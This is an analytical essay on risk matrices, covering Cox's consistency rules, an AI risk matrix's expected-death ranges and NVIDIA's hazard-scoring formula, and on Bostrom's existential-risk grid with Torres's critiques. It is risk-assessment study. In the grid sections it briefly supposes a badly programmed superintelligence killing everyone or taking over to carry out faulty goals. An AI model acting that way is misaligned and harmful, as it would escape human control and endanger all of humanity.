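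The bottom row and the left-hand column also cannot contain a red cell. Probabilities in the bottom row go down to zero, so every cell there contains some risks with almost no expected loss, however bad the consequence. Consequences in the left-hand column also go down to zero, so the same is true there, however high the probability. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

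Under *betweenness*, one of two more rules that Cox adds, a small increase in both probability and consequence should not take a risk straight from green to red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of another colour. No two-by-two matrix can satisfy this rule, because a line through the centre goes directly from the low cell to the high one.

The aim of *consistent colouring* is to give equal risks equal colours. No matrix can do this everywhere, because the curves cut through the cells, and Cox requires it only at the extremes. A cell should be red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. It should be green if the reverse holds. Other colours are for cells that lie between red and green cells, or that contain both risks larger than some in red cells and risks smaller than some in green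 cells.

Cox's theorem states that if a matrix follows all three rules, its left-hand column and bottom row are entirely green, and its second column from the left and second row from the bottom contain no red. The part about the second row and column follows from the proof above, because their cells share edges with green ones. With three colours, a three-by-three matrix can have only one pattern:

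| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one pattern, with four red cells in the top right corner.

These rules keep red above green, but they can still rate a risk yellow when its expected loss is smaller than that of a green one. If the bands are equally wide, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, with an expected loss of 0.3, while a risk with a probability and a consequence of 0.4 is yellow, with an expected loss of only 0.16. Anyone worried about catastrophes will also dislike the bottom row being entirely green, because it gives unlikely catastrophes the lowest rating. The power-grid matrix near the start departs from Cox's pattern by giving an unlikely national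 blackout a medium rating.

### Expected deaths in a matrix for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix for AI has far more cells. Its bands have numerical limits, so readers can check how well the ratings track expected losses. The table below counts only deaths and assumes that no disaster can kill more than eight billion people.

| Rating | Smallest expected deaths | Largest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
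| 9 | 350,000 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 4,000 | 80 million |
| 7 | 70 | 5 million |
| 6 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5,000 |

Because of range compression, two risks rated 6 can differ in expected deaths by a factor of almost 100,000. At the low end is a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths, or 5 expected deaths. At the high end is a just under 1 in 1,000 chance of just under 500 million deaths, or almost 500,000 expected deaths.

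The ranges also overlap a great deal, so a risk with fewer expected deaths can get a higher rating. For example, a 0.9% chance that an AI system kills five billion people has 45 million expected deaths and is rated 8. An 11% chance of four million deaths is rated 9, although its 440,000 expected deaths are less than a hundredth as many.

A risk rated 6 can have more expected deaths than a risk rated 9. For example, a 0.095% chance of 480 million deaths is rated 6 and gives 456,000 expected deaths, while an 11% chance of 3.6 million deaths is rated 9 and gives 396,000.

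This matrix still passes Cox's minimum test, weak consistency, because every risk rated 9 is far bigger than every risk rated 0. The test compares only the top and bottom ratings, so a matrix with ten ratings can pass it and still put many of the risks in between in the wrong order.

Wisakanto and colleagues do give readers a way to catch such mistakes. Their tool produces a table of how many scenarios fall into each cell, along with the summary and the log of the assessors' reasoning, and they advise people to use all of these together. A reader who does so can see that the 8 stands for a chance of losing most of humanity, which the ratings alone don't show.

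### Whether aversion to catastrophe could justify the ratings

Expected deaths may be the wrong standard for rating risks. Many people think one disaster with a thousand victims is worse than a thousand accidents with one victim each, because a disaster can destroy whole communities and overwhelm the services survivors need. On this view, a matrix should give rare catastrophes a higher rating than they would get from expected deaths alone.

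Someone who is especially worried about catastrophes could accept some of the ratings. For example, a 1 in 50 million chance of 600 million deaths (12 expected deaths) rates 6, while a 50% chance of 600 deaths (300 expected deaths) rates only 5.

However, aversion to catastrophe cannot justify giving a score of 8 to a disaster that would kill five billion people and a 9 to one that would kill four million. Someone averse to catastrophe counts each death at least as much in a large disaster as in a small one. The larger disaster would kill 1,250 times as many people, so for them it is at least 1,250 times as bad. Its probability is only about 12 times lower, so it is still at least 100 times worse after weighting by probability, and any extra aversion widens the gap.

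Anyone defending the ratings would have to believe that killing 1,250 times as many people is less than about 12 times as bad, which is the opposite of aversion to catastrophe. The reversal between the risks rated 6 and 9 has the same problem, since the one rated 6 could kill over 130 times as many people.

### Multiplying the scores

Many organisations number their bands for likelihood and consequence and multiply the two numbers, instead of choosing a rating for each cell. BSO, a service body for the public health system in Northern Ireland, scores each from 1 to 5 (BSO, 2026). A product of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 is moderate, 8 to 12 is high and 15 to 25 is extreme. A rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a negligible harm that is almost certain.

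Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why multiplying likelihood and severity scores is wrong. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, on which doubling the number doubles the quantity, but these scores are ordinal and show only rank. Few people would multiply the words "likely" and "moderate", but the calculation looks reasonable once the words have numbers attached.

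Multiplying likelihood and death scores from the British register's bands can put risks in the wrong order. A 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, so the product would be 5. A 0.5% chance of 100 deaths scores 2 for likelihood and 3 for deaths, so the product would be 6. The second risk would rank higher, although its expected deaths are 0.5 and the first risk's are 2.

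Adding the scores works much better on a scale like this. Each extra point means the quantity is about five times larger, so adding scores corresponds to multiplying the quantities. The larger disaster would get 1 + 5 = 6 and the smaller one 2 + 3 = 5.

Scoring single events can also mislead, even when nobody multiplies the scores. Krisper repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, rated with an older edition of the American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the ten-pound leak rates high and the one-ounce leak medium, because a spill of one ounce is negligible. Over a week, though, the one-ounce leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the other leak. A chatbot that makes millions of tiny mistakes could be overlooked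 in the same way.

AI companies multiply scores too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the policies of 12 companies for managing catastrophic risks, and quote one that scores each hazard from 1 to 64. The company is NVIDIA, best known for its AI chips. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give its formula:

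risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency gets 1 to 4 points. The other four factors each get 0.5, 1 or 2, so each bracket can reach 4 and the maximum score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

The formula has no term for the number of people harmed. Its severity score is the sum of duration and speed of onset, so a sudden, permanent injury to one person scores as high as the sudden extinction of humanity. The frequency points also hide most of the differences in probability, because a "high probability" gets only four times as many points as a "very low probability".

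As a result, a hazard with a very low probability can never score above 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it would kill everyone. But a glitch that happens often, strikes instantly and soon passes scores 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 20 if it is also hard to detect and occurs uniformly.

In NVIDIA's worked example, a model that could spread disinformation scores 49 at first and 5 after the company blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of use and adds a watermark. Ratios of such scores have no clear meaning, so the 90% drop in score doesn't show a 90% drop in risk. Also, no combination of the published points gives 49.

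Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of each risk matters less than how risks compare across models. Comparing risks is a sensible aim, but this kind of score is a poor way to do it.

### Matrices in the oil industry

The petroleum engineers Philip Thomas and Reidar Bratvold and the decision analyst Eric Bickel checked whether people who recommend matrices avoid these mistakes. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the petroleum industry magazine JPT, describes their review. They searched a database of industry papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped the 120 published before 2000 and kept the 68 that both recommended and demonstrated a matrix. Removing repeated examples left 30.

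Most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. One kind of matrix put every loss above $20 million in its top category, so a loss just over that amount would have fallen in the same category as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP.

Five of the 30 papers numbered their bands downwards, so that 1 meant the most likely or the most severe, and the other 25 numbered them upwards. This arbitrary choice can change the order of the risks if people multiply the scores. On a five-point scale that runs upwards, a risk with likelihood 5 and severity 1 scores 5, while a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6 and ranks first. If the scale runs downwards, the same risks score 1 × 5 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12. A lower score now means more danger, so the risk that scores 5 ranks first.

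Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also found that a small change in the width of the bands could greatly change the ranking. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk, and Cox had found little rigorous research on the question. These findings don't show that matrices make decisions worse in practice, because the review looked at how engineers designed their matrices and did not follow what companies did with them.

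### How people read matrices

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two experiments with members of the British public. They modelled their matrices on the National Risk Register and asked participants about imaginary floods.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people were randomly assigned to see a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two floods had seen the larger cut in likelihood. The average scores were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the square one, 7.75 for the logarithmic one and 7.21 for the text. Only the logarithmic matrix led to significantly higher scores than the text, and the difference was small.

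The second experiment, with 1,273 different people, also varied the labels on the scales. Half of the scales were labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the other half 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, to match the real fivefold steps. Everyone read that each level was five times greater than the one before, but people who saw the 1-to-625 labels still did better, getting 10.39 of 18 questions right on average, compared with 7.61 for the others.

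Part of the gain could have come from questions about how many times more likely one flood was than another, because geometric labels make those answers easier to read off. Sutherland and colleagues still found a clear benefit after removing these questions. People with geometric labels did very slightly worse at reading off a flood's likelihood or impact, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar.

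In both experiments, people mildly preferred reducing the impact of a flood to reducing its likelihood, and the design of the matrix did not affect this preference.

Most participants had no experience with risk matrices, and each saw only one or two risks at a time, so a trained team using a matrix with many risks might do better or worse. The experiments also left out the colours and overall ratings, so they tested how well people understand the scales but not whether a red cell misleads them. Still, ordinary readers of a numbered matrix will probably misjudge how far apart two risks are, even if the designer has put both in the right cells.

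### What repairs can fix

Uneven bands cause much of the trouble with sizes. When both axes are logarithmic, each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, and all risks with the same expected loss lie on a straight diagonal line. If the steps on both axes are the same size and each diagonal of cells has its own rating, ranking errors are limited. With tenfold steps, each rating covers a hundredfold range of expected loss. Rank reversals can then occur only between neighbouring ratings, and the lower-rated risk can have at most ten times the expected loss of the higher-rated one.

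The matrix for AI already has tenfold steps for likelihood, but most of its severity bands are far wider. Ten tenfold bands would cover everything from one death to ten billion. A risk's score could then be its severity band, numbered from 1 to 10, plus its existing likelihood level, from 1 to 8. The 0.9% chance of five billion deaths would score 10 + 6 = 16, and the 11% chance of four million would score 7 + 8 = 15, which is the right order. The risks that previously scored 6 and 9 would score 14 and 15. They would still be in the wrong order, but their expected deaths are so close that it would hardly matter.

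Logarithmic scales also remove the need for a green bottom row, provided that the lowest band has a floor above zero. Open-ended bands bring the problems back. The British matrix has one for likelihoods below 0.2% and another for more than 1,000 deaths, and an AI catastrophe could easily belong in both.

Geometric labels also make multiplication roughly right, if they are in proportion to the real quantities. The two disasters that multiplication put in the wrong order would get 1 × 625 = 625 and 5 × 25 = 125, so the larger one would come first. Range compression remains, because everything inside a cell still gets the same label.

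A different defence of matrices does not depend on the ratings being accurate. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices prompt useful discussion, keep workshops on track and bring some consistency to setting priorities. In Talbot's own example, five risks rated medium have expected losses from $9,000 to $10 million, while one rated high has an expected loss of only $90,000. Talbot also points out that many people read Cox as condemning matrices, when Cox's advice was to use them "with caution" and to explain the judgements behind them.

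The discussion may well be valuable, although a team could have it without a matrix. The information company Wolters Kluwer advises spending less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time working out how an accident could happen and which safeguards would stop it. This seems like good advice for AI, because a list of the steps leading to a disaster is useful even to someone who rejects the final rating.

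A matrix may suit weather warnings. A forecaster has to turn a complicated forecast into one of a few warning levels, and the public has only a few possible responses, such as preparing or leaving. Giving somewhat different storms the same warning does little harm if people should respond to them the same way.

Warning matrices can still give a lower warning when the risk has risen. Suppose a weather service looks up only the most likely severity in its matrix. On Monday it forecasts a 40% chance of a severe storm, a 30% chance of a moderate one and a 30% chance of none, so it issues a severe warning. On Tuesday it forecasts a 45% chance of a severe storm and a 55% chance of a moderate one. Both kinds of storm are now more likely, but the warning level falls because the most likely outcome is a moderate storm.

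*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) offers a framework for preventing perverse results like this, using probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard or its effects will be. One rule that would work here is to find the chance of a storm at least as bad as each severity level, look up the warning for each level, and issue the highest. If the matrix never lowers a warning when the likelihood rises, the warning issued cannot fall when all those chances have risen. The framework also includes a consistent way to evaluate warnings, which addresses the lack of testing. Weather services can use it because storms are frequent enough to compare forecasts with outcomes, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way.

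Even with these repairs, a matrix doesn't show how to spend a budget, which Cox lists as a separate fault. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on the power grid has an expected loss of £100 million and AI-assisted fraud has one of £20 million. A perfect matrix would put the attack first. But if £5 million could cut either the risk of the attack by 2% or the risk of fraud by half, spending it on the grid would prevent £2 million of expected losses, while spending it on fraud would prevent £10 million.

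## How Bostrom's scope and intensity axes single out existential risks

Risk matrices usually put human extinction at the far end of a severity band that also contains much smaller disasters. Bostrom drew the 2002 grid to keep the two apart. These are its six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
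| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Bostrom applies the same test of intensity in every row, whether the target is one person, a group or all of humankind. Besides death, he counts permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence as terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people.

The global endurable cell includes far worse harms than a thinner ozone layer. Bostrom puts moderate global warming and major worldwide recessions there, and possibly a stifling "dark age" across the whole planet, provided it eventually ends. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan also falls outside the X cell, because humanity would keep its long-term prospects, although the war could be terminal for the cities it hit. The effects of an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union, however, might have lasted long enough to count as global and terminal.

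### Why the X cell needs its own approach

Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in time to use the lesson, because it either kills everyone or does irreversible harm. Survivors living under a permanent tyranny, for instance, might understand exactly what went wrong but be unable to fix it.

Most safety work relies on learning from failure. Engineers investigate a crash and change the design, and health officials prepare better for the next epidemic. Bostrom argues that our instincts and institutions grew out of trial and error with accidents, wars and diseases, none of which settled humanity's long-term fate. Risk matrices also depend on trial and error. If a hazard rated "remote" happens three times in a year, the assessor can see that the rating was wrong, but an assessor who underrates an existential risk gets no such correction.

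Precautions against existential risks therefore have to work the first time, and people have to pay for them before any disaster has shown that they are needed. Bostrom expects people to spend too little on them because protection from extinction is a global public good. Everybody benefits from it whoever pays, so a country that bears the whole cost gets only a small share of the benefit. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) adds that most of the people who would benefit have not been born, and so cannot offer the present generation anything in return. The paper, which *Global Policy* published in 2013, contains the latest of the three versions of the grid.

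Acting on forecasts is also dangerous. Bostrom warns that people could exploit speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. Clumsy attempts at foresight could even raise existential risk overall. A world government set up to prevent one catastrophe might cause another by becoming a permanent tyranny.

### Ruin that people survive

Bostrom's definition of "existential risk" covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, though people often use the term to mean only extinction. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, compares the loss of potential to what a life sentence or severe brain damage does to one person. The Effective Altruism Forum post *clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* sensibly recommends the word "extinction"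 to anyone who means only that.

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". The 2013 classes replace these names and rest on *technological maturity*, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. The two sets match only roughly:

| 2013 class | What happens | Nearest 2002 class | One of Bostrom's examples |
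|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch | A stable world government blocks further progress |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and cannot be put right | Shriek, or a whimper if the decline is gradual | Machines replace people but have no conscious experience |
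| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Some whimpers | Hostile extraterrestrials conquer a flourishing civilisation |

The same hazard can lead to more than one class of outcome. In 2002 Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang, because it might kill everyone, and also as a shriek, because it might take over and carry out its faulty goals without ending intelligent life. A group that controlled the first superintelligence could also produce a shriek by imposing its own narrow values on the world. Fixing the programming would not prevent this, because the machine would already be doing what its owners wanted.

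Under Bostrom's definition, humanity could also suffer an existential catastrophe by being too cautious. If people never developed advanced technology, they would never realise most of their potential, and this would count as permanent stagnation. The institute gives this as one reason not to stop technological progress, though it supports stopping or delaying particular technologies, such as biological weapons.

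Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, not only our species. This makes the superintelligent machine harder to classify, because it is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. If it killed every human and carried on, intelligent life would not strictly have ended. According to the institute, replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but it might be one if the machines had far worse lives than people do. Converting the solar system into a calculator for one mathematical problem would presumably count as such a catastrophe. The example therefore stays in the X cell, but partly because of a judgement about what makes a future valuable.

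Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk depends partly on values. It is a question of fact whether humanity has died out or stopped developing, but deciding whether it has wasted its potential requires a value judgment. Two people who agreed on every prediction about a future run by machines could still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

### How the grid changed in 2008 and 2013

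The original rule for the X cell was "global and terminal". Ageing seems to meet this rule because it affects people everywhere and eventually kills most of them, but it does not threaten the species, because each generation leaves children. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, put future generations in a separate row, and Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that ageing was the reason.

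| | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of scope | Personal, local, global | Personal, local, global, trans-generational | Personal, local, global, trans-generational, pan-generational |
| Levels of harm | Endurable, terminal | Imperceptible, endurable, terminal | Imperceptible, endurable, crushing |
| Name of the harm axis | Intensity | Intensity | Severity |
| Cells | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Rule for X | Global and terminal | Trans-generational and terminal | At least pan-generational and at least crushing |

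The "imperceptible" column is for harms that people would barely notice, such as the loss of one hair or the extra congestion from one car. It doesn't affect where existential risks are placed on the grid.

Bostrom changed the meaning of "trans-generational" between the two versions of the grid. In 2008 it meant that a risk would affect all the generations that could come to exist. In 2013 it meant only "numerous generations", and he added a "pan-generational" row for risks that affect all or almost all generations. Anyone who combines the 2008 rule with the 2013 definitions will therefore put too many risks in the X cell. For example, a terrible regime that lasted 500 years and then collapsed would be trans-generational in the 2013 sense, but humanity could still have a long and good future after it.

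"Crushing" also covers cases that "terminal" did not. The 2002 grid classed a decade-long Nazi-style regime as endurable, but the 2013 grid puts "ephemeral global tyranny" in the crushing column. This is because the severity axis now measures how badly the affected people are harmed, while the scope axis measures how many generations are affected. The 2002 grid did not separate the two, because it classed risks by whether humankind as a whole could recover.

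Both later grids add two possible extensions in brackets. A "cosmic" risk would destroy the chance of intelligent life arising in any part of the universe we could ever affect. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a physics experiment that sets off a bubble of destruction expanding at the speed of light, which seems to qualify. "Hellish" severity covers fates worse than death, such as permanent and extreme slavery. The 2013 rule includes the words "at least" because risks beyond the X cell in either direction are also existential.

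*Global catastrophic risks* are a broader category, which Bostrom and Cirkovic place in the four cells where the scope is global or trans-generational and the intensity is endurable or terminal. Existential risks occupy the worst of these four cells. Extending the broader category to the pan-generational row of the 2013 grid brings the total to six cells.

Bostrom and Cirkovic leave the lower limit for a global catastrophe vague. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion is too small, while one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion is large enough, even if part of the world escapes. Both world wars and the Black Death therefore qualify. *Risk Decomposition*, a textbook chapter on AI risk, reprints the description of the 2013 grid but uses a much higher threshold for catastrophic risks, about 10% of the world's population. That is now roughly 800 million people, 80 times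 the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic consider enough. Two reports on "catastrophic" AI risk may therefore be describing disasters of very different sizes.

### Six AI outcomes on the grid

Here is one way to place six AI outcomes on the 2013 grid. The first four are ordinary harms or disasters that humanity would survive, and the last two are existential.

| Outcome | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|
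| A swindler with a cloned voice takes one person's savings | Personal | Endurable |
| A skin cancer classifier misses a cancer and the patient dies | Personal | Crushing |
| An AI-assisted attack blacks out one country for a week | Local | Endurable |
| Terrorists use an AI model to help design a virus that kills 50 million people | Global | Endurable |
| A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone and turns the solar system into a calculator | Pan-generational | Crushing |
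| A regime uses AI to keep a harsh global tyranny in power permanently | Pan-generational | Crushing |

The virus is the hardest case to classify. Bostrom and Cirkovic put the Spanish flu in the global endurable cell, and the table follows them. But the flu killed tens of millions of people, and it was not endurable for them. Someone who counted only the dead as "affected" would call the virus crushing, and might also doubt that it was global, since 50 million is less than 1% of the world's population. So counting only the victims instead of everyone exposed can change both the scope and the intensity.

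The missed cancer could also move to a different cell of the grid, because "local" in Bostrom's 2013 paper includes harm to a distinct group as well as to a region. If the classifier kept missing cancers on dark skin in hospitals around the country, the outcome would be better described as a local harm, with each death as a personal harm within it. The fraud would become crushing if the victim fell into permanent and severe poverty.

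The blackout seems to be in the right cell, and *Risk Decomposition* also treats attacks on power grids as localised harm. But Bostrom's 2002 levels of scope refer to the people "directly affected", and a disaster can have much wider indirect effects. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that existential outcomes can come from several interacting processes, many of which would seem too minor on their own to count even as global catastrophic risks. A week without power would probably not end civilisation, but it might do more damage during a war and a famine. Someone who took this argument seriously would place the whole chain of events on the grid, as well as each event in it.

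The tyranny belongs in the X cell only if it is permanent, and nobody could tell on its first day whether it would last ten years or a billion. Bostrom notes that ubiquitous surveillance and drugs that control behaviour might make a regime impossible to overthrow. But he also argues that the longer the period one considers, the less likely humanity is to stay at the same level of technology without either breaking free or collapsing. A careful assessor would split the entry into tyrannies of different lengths, since only the permanent one is existential.

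A comfortable tyranny is harder to place on the grid than a harsh one. Bostrom's 2002 examples of crunches include a world like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content. Their quality of life would be drastically lower than what humanity could otherwise have achieved, but not drastically lower than ours. Bostrom and Cirkovic use the first comparison in their definition. Someone who thinks that people can lose only what they already have would take this regime out of the X cell.

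### Why Bostrom gives the corner priority

Bostrom claims that existential risks are more serious than other risks of the same probability. To show how much more serious, he uses a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit imagines three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks most people believe that the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% is bigger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit believes the difference between the two wars is much bigger.

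Parfit's conclusion depends on counting the people who would never be born as well as those killed. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more, so he would be wrong if only deaths counted. But civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. If the 80 million survivors of the first war rebuilt, almost all of human history could still lie ahead, and the second war would rule that out.

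Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors rebuilding. If they never did, the war that killed 99% would also be an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom calls unrecovered collapse, and the difference in badness between the two wars would be much smaller. The example therefore supports putting the boundary at permanent loss, whatever the death toll, with 100% deaths as the clearest case.

Bostrom then puts a number on the loss. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, there could be

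10⁹ people × 10⁹ years = 10¹⁸ years of human life.

At 100 years per life, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Now suppose that someone cuts the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.999999%. As a fraction, this cut is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. (The institute's page gives ten billion lives for the same cut, which is 100 times too many. It looks as if someone treated a millionth of a percentage point as a millionth.)

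Nearly all of the gain comes from people who do not exist yet. If we counted only the eight billion people alive today, the same cut in risk would be worth 80 lives. Counting future people makes it more than a million times as valuable, so anyone who gives them little or no weight can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion.

Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as the most conservative of the estimates because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. With both included, he gets at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right and considers cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point. He values this cut at 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰. The error hardly affects his argument, since both figures are far larger than the number of people who have ever lived.

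On the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, a 1 in 100 million chance of an existential catastrophe is as bad as a disaster that is certain to kill 100 million people but leaves humanity's long-term future intact. The AI matrix by Wisakanto and colleagues would rate the first risk 6 and the second 9, so it gives lost future lives far less weight than Bostrom's argument does.

The 10¹⁶ figure also assumes that if humanity avoids this catastrophe, it will survive for the whole billion years. Bostrom recognises that the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on what happens afterwards, including whether another one ruins the future. He thinks the chance of later ruin might be low once humanity reaches technological maturity, because people in many space colonies could survive a disaster on any one planet. Before then, other existential risks could cut the future short, and the simple multiplication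 leaves them out.

In an earlier argument, quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, Bostrom says that for a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonisation by over 10 million years. If the future lasted a billion years, for example, a 10-million-year delay would use up 1% of it, which is about as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it.

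People alive today might see such a delay very differently. In 2002 Bostrom considered someone who judged a future mainly by whether people now alive got to enjoy it. Without a breakthrough in extending life, even a smooth transition to a far more advanced civilisation in 80 years would be an existential disaster by that standard, because almost everyone now alive would have died first. He left this question of values open.

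### The maxipok rule and its limits

Bostrom turns the argument into a rule of thumb called *maxipok*: "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where an outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. He proposes it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole.

Suppose a government must choose between two AI policies. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of an OK outcome but slows economic growth. The other gives an 89% chance and makes everyone richer. Maxipok favours the cautious policy. If both gave a 90% chance, maxipok would not favour either, and the government could choose the policy that made people richer.

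Maxipok differs from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some existential risk remains whatever we do, so the worst case of every action includes extinction. Bostrom points out that a follower of maximin would therefore have to assume that extinction was coming and choose whatever was most enjoyable until then. Maxipok avoids this because it depends on how likely extinction is.

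Bostrom's case for maxipok explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. It also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place, or on whether the person already exists. Without the last assumption, the 10¹⁶ lives would not count in the calculation.

Bostrom argues that many other moral views also favour preventing existential catastrophes. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Others might say we have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These views support reducing existential risk, but someone who feels loyal to the human project has no obvious reason to value a cut of one millionth of a percentage point in that risk as highly as 100 million lives. Bostrom admits that moral theories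 may differ a great deal about how much priority to give existential risk, and cites the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks it largely does not matter when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon.

Another argument requires fewer assumptions about which future is best. We may be confused about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open until we understand it better. An existential catastrophe would permanently close most of those options. This argument works even for someone who does not know how to count future lives, though they must still have some concern for what happens after the present generation.

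Bostrom also writes that maxipok is not "a principle of absolute validity", because people have other moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He adds that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one. In a note to the 2013 paper, he says that theories which add up value have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. These problems matter a great deal here, because the most striking results come from multiplying vast numbers of lives by tiny changes in probability.

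According to the institute's page, reducing existential risk is a dominant priority only under certain moral assumptions, and only when people use methods that do not violate moral duties. In 2002 Bostrom argued that an extreme case could override those duties. In his example, if a country refused to control a technology that would soon let a lone attacker destroy the biosphere, and all attempts at persuasion had failed, other countries would have a responsibility to use force, though no more than necessary. He added that it might be right to compensate the people of the country attacked, since many of them would bear little or no blame for their leaders' actions.

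## Objections to the scope and intensity grid

Critics object to the axes of Bostrom's grid, its account of whose end matters, the values behind it and its omission of causes. Some of these objections, if accepted, would change which cell a risk belongs in, while others would change only the names of the cells.

### Space and time on one axis

The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, made the most detailed criticism of the axes. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) points out that the 2008 grid's "personal", "local" and "global" describe how widely a harm spreads, while "trans-generational" describes how long it lasts. Every harm has both an extent and a duration, so a single axis cannot record both.

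The grid has no cell for a harm that is both personal and trans-generational. Suppose a mutation in one person's egg or sperm cells causes a survivable disease. The disease may affect only one person at any moment, but it can pass from parent to child indefinitely.

Torres would replace the scope axis with two separate ones. Spatial scope is how many people a harm affects at a given moment, and temporal scope is how many it affects over a stretch of time. With intensity as the third axis, this gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. Here are the six endurable ones, filled with Torres's own examples:

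| Spatial scope | Generational | Transgenerational |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A survivable skin cancer | A survivable inherited mutation |
| Local | Superstorm Sandy in New York | The bombing of Hiroshima |
| Global | The volcanic winter after the Toba eruption | A permanent, oppressive world government |

Torres explicitly set aside the pan-generational row that Bostrom added in 2013. That row deals with one of Torres's other complaints, which is that "permanent" is too strict. If civilisation lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered, the damage would not strictly be permanent. But a collapse that spoiled the first 990 million years of a billion-year future would affect almost all generations, so it would qualify for the new row. (Bostrom's definition in words still requires permanence.)

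The 2013 grid does not solve the problem of classifying the mutation, however. It now has three rows for space and two for time, but both time rows are for harms to humanity as a whole. Torres's objection therefore succeeds against this version too.

The objection mostly affects the lower rows, because an existential risk is both global and lasting in either scheme. But the lower rows matter for AI. If one government used AI surveillance to subjugate an ethnic minority for centuries, Bostrom's grid would class the harm as local, the same scope as a recession. Torres's version would also show that the harm lasted for generations.

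### Ageing and genocide as tests

Ageing is harder to classify, and the 2008 grid has a question mark beside it. Torres classes ageing as global, terminal and generational because every person dies but the population lives on.

Torres correctly concludes that ageing is not an existential risk, but the extra axis does not produce that result. Ageing has killed people in every generation, so if we count the people affected over a long stretch of time, as Torres proposes, it is transgenerational and would be an existential risk. Torres avoids this only by switching from counting people to asking whether the population survives.

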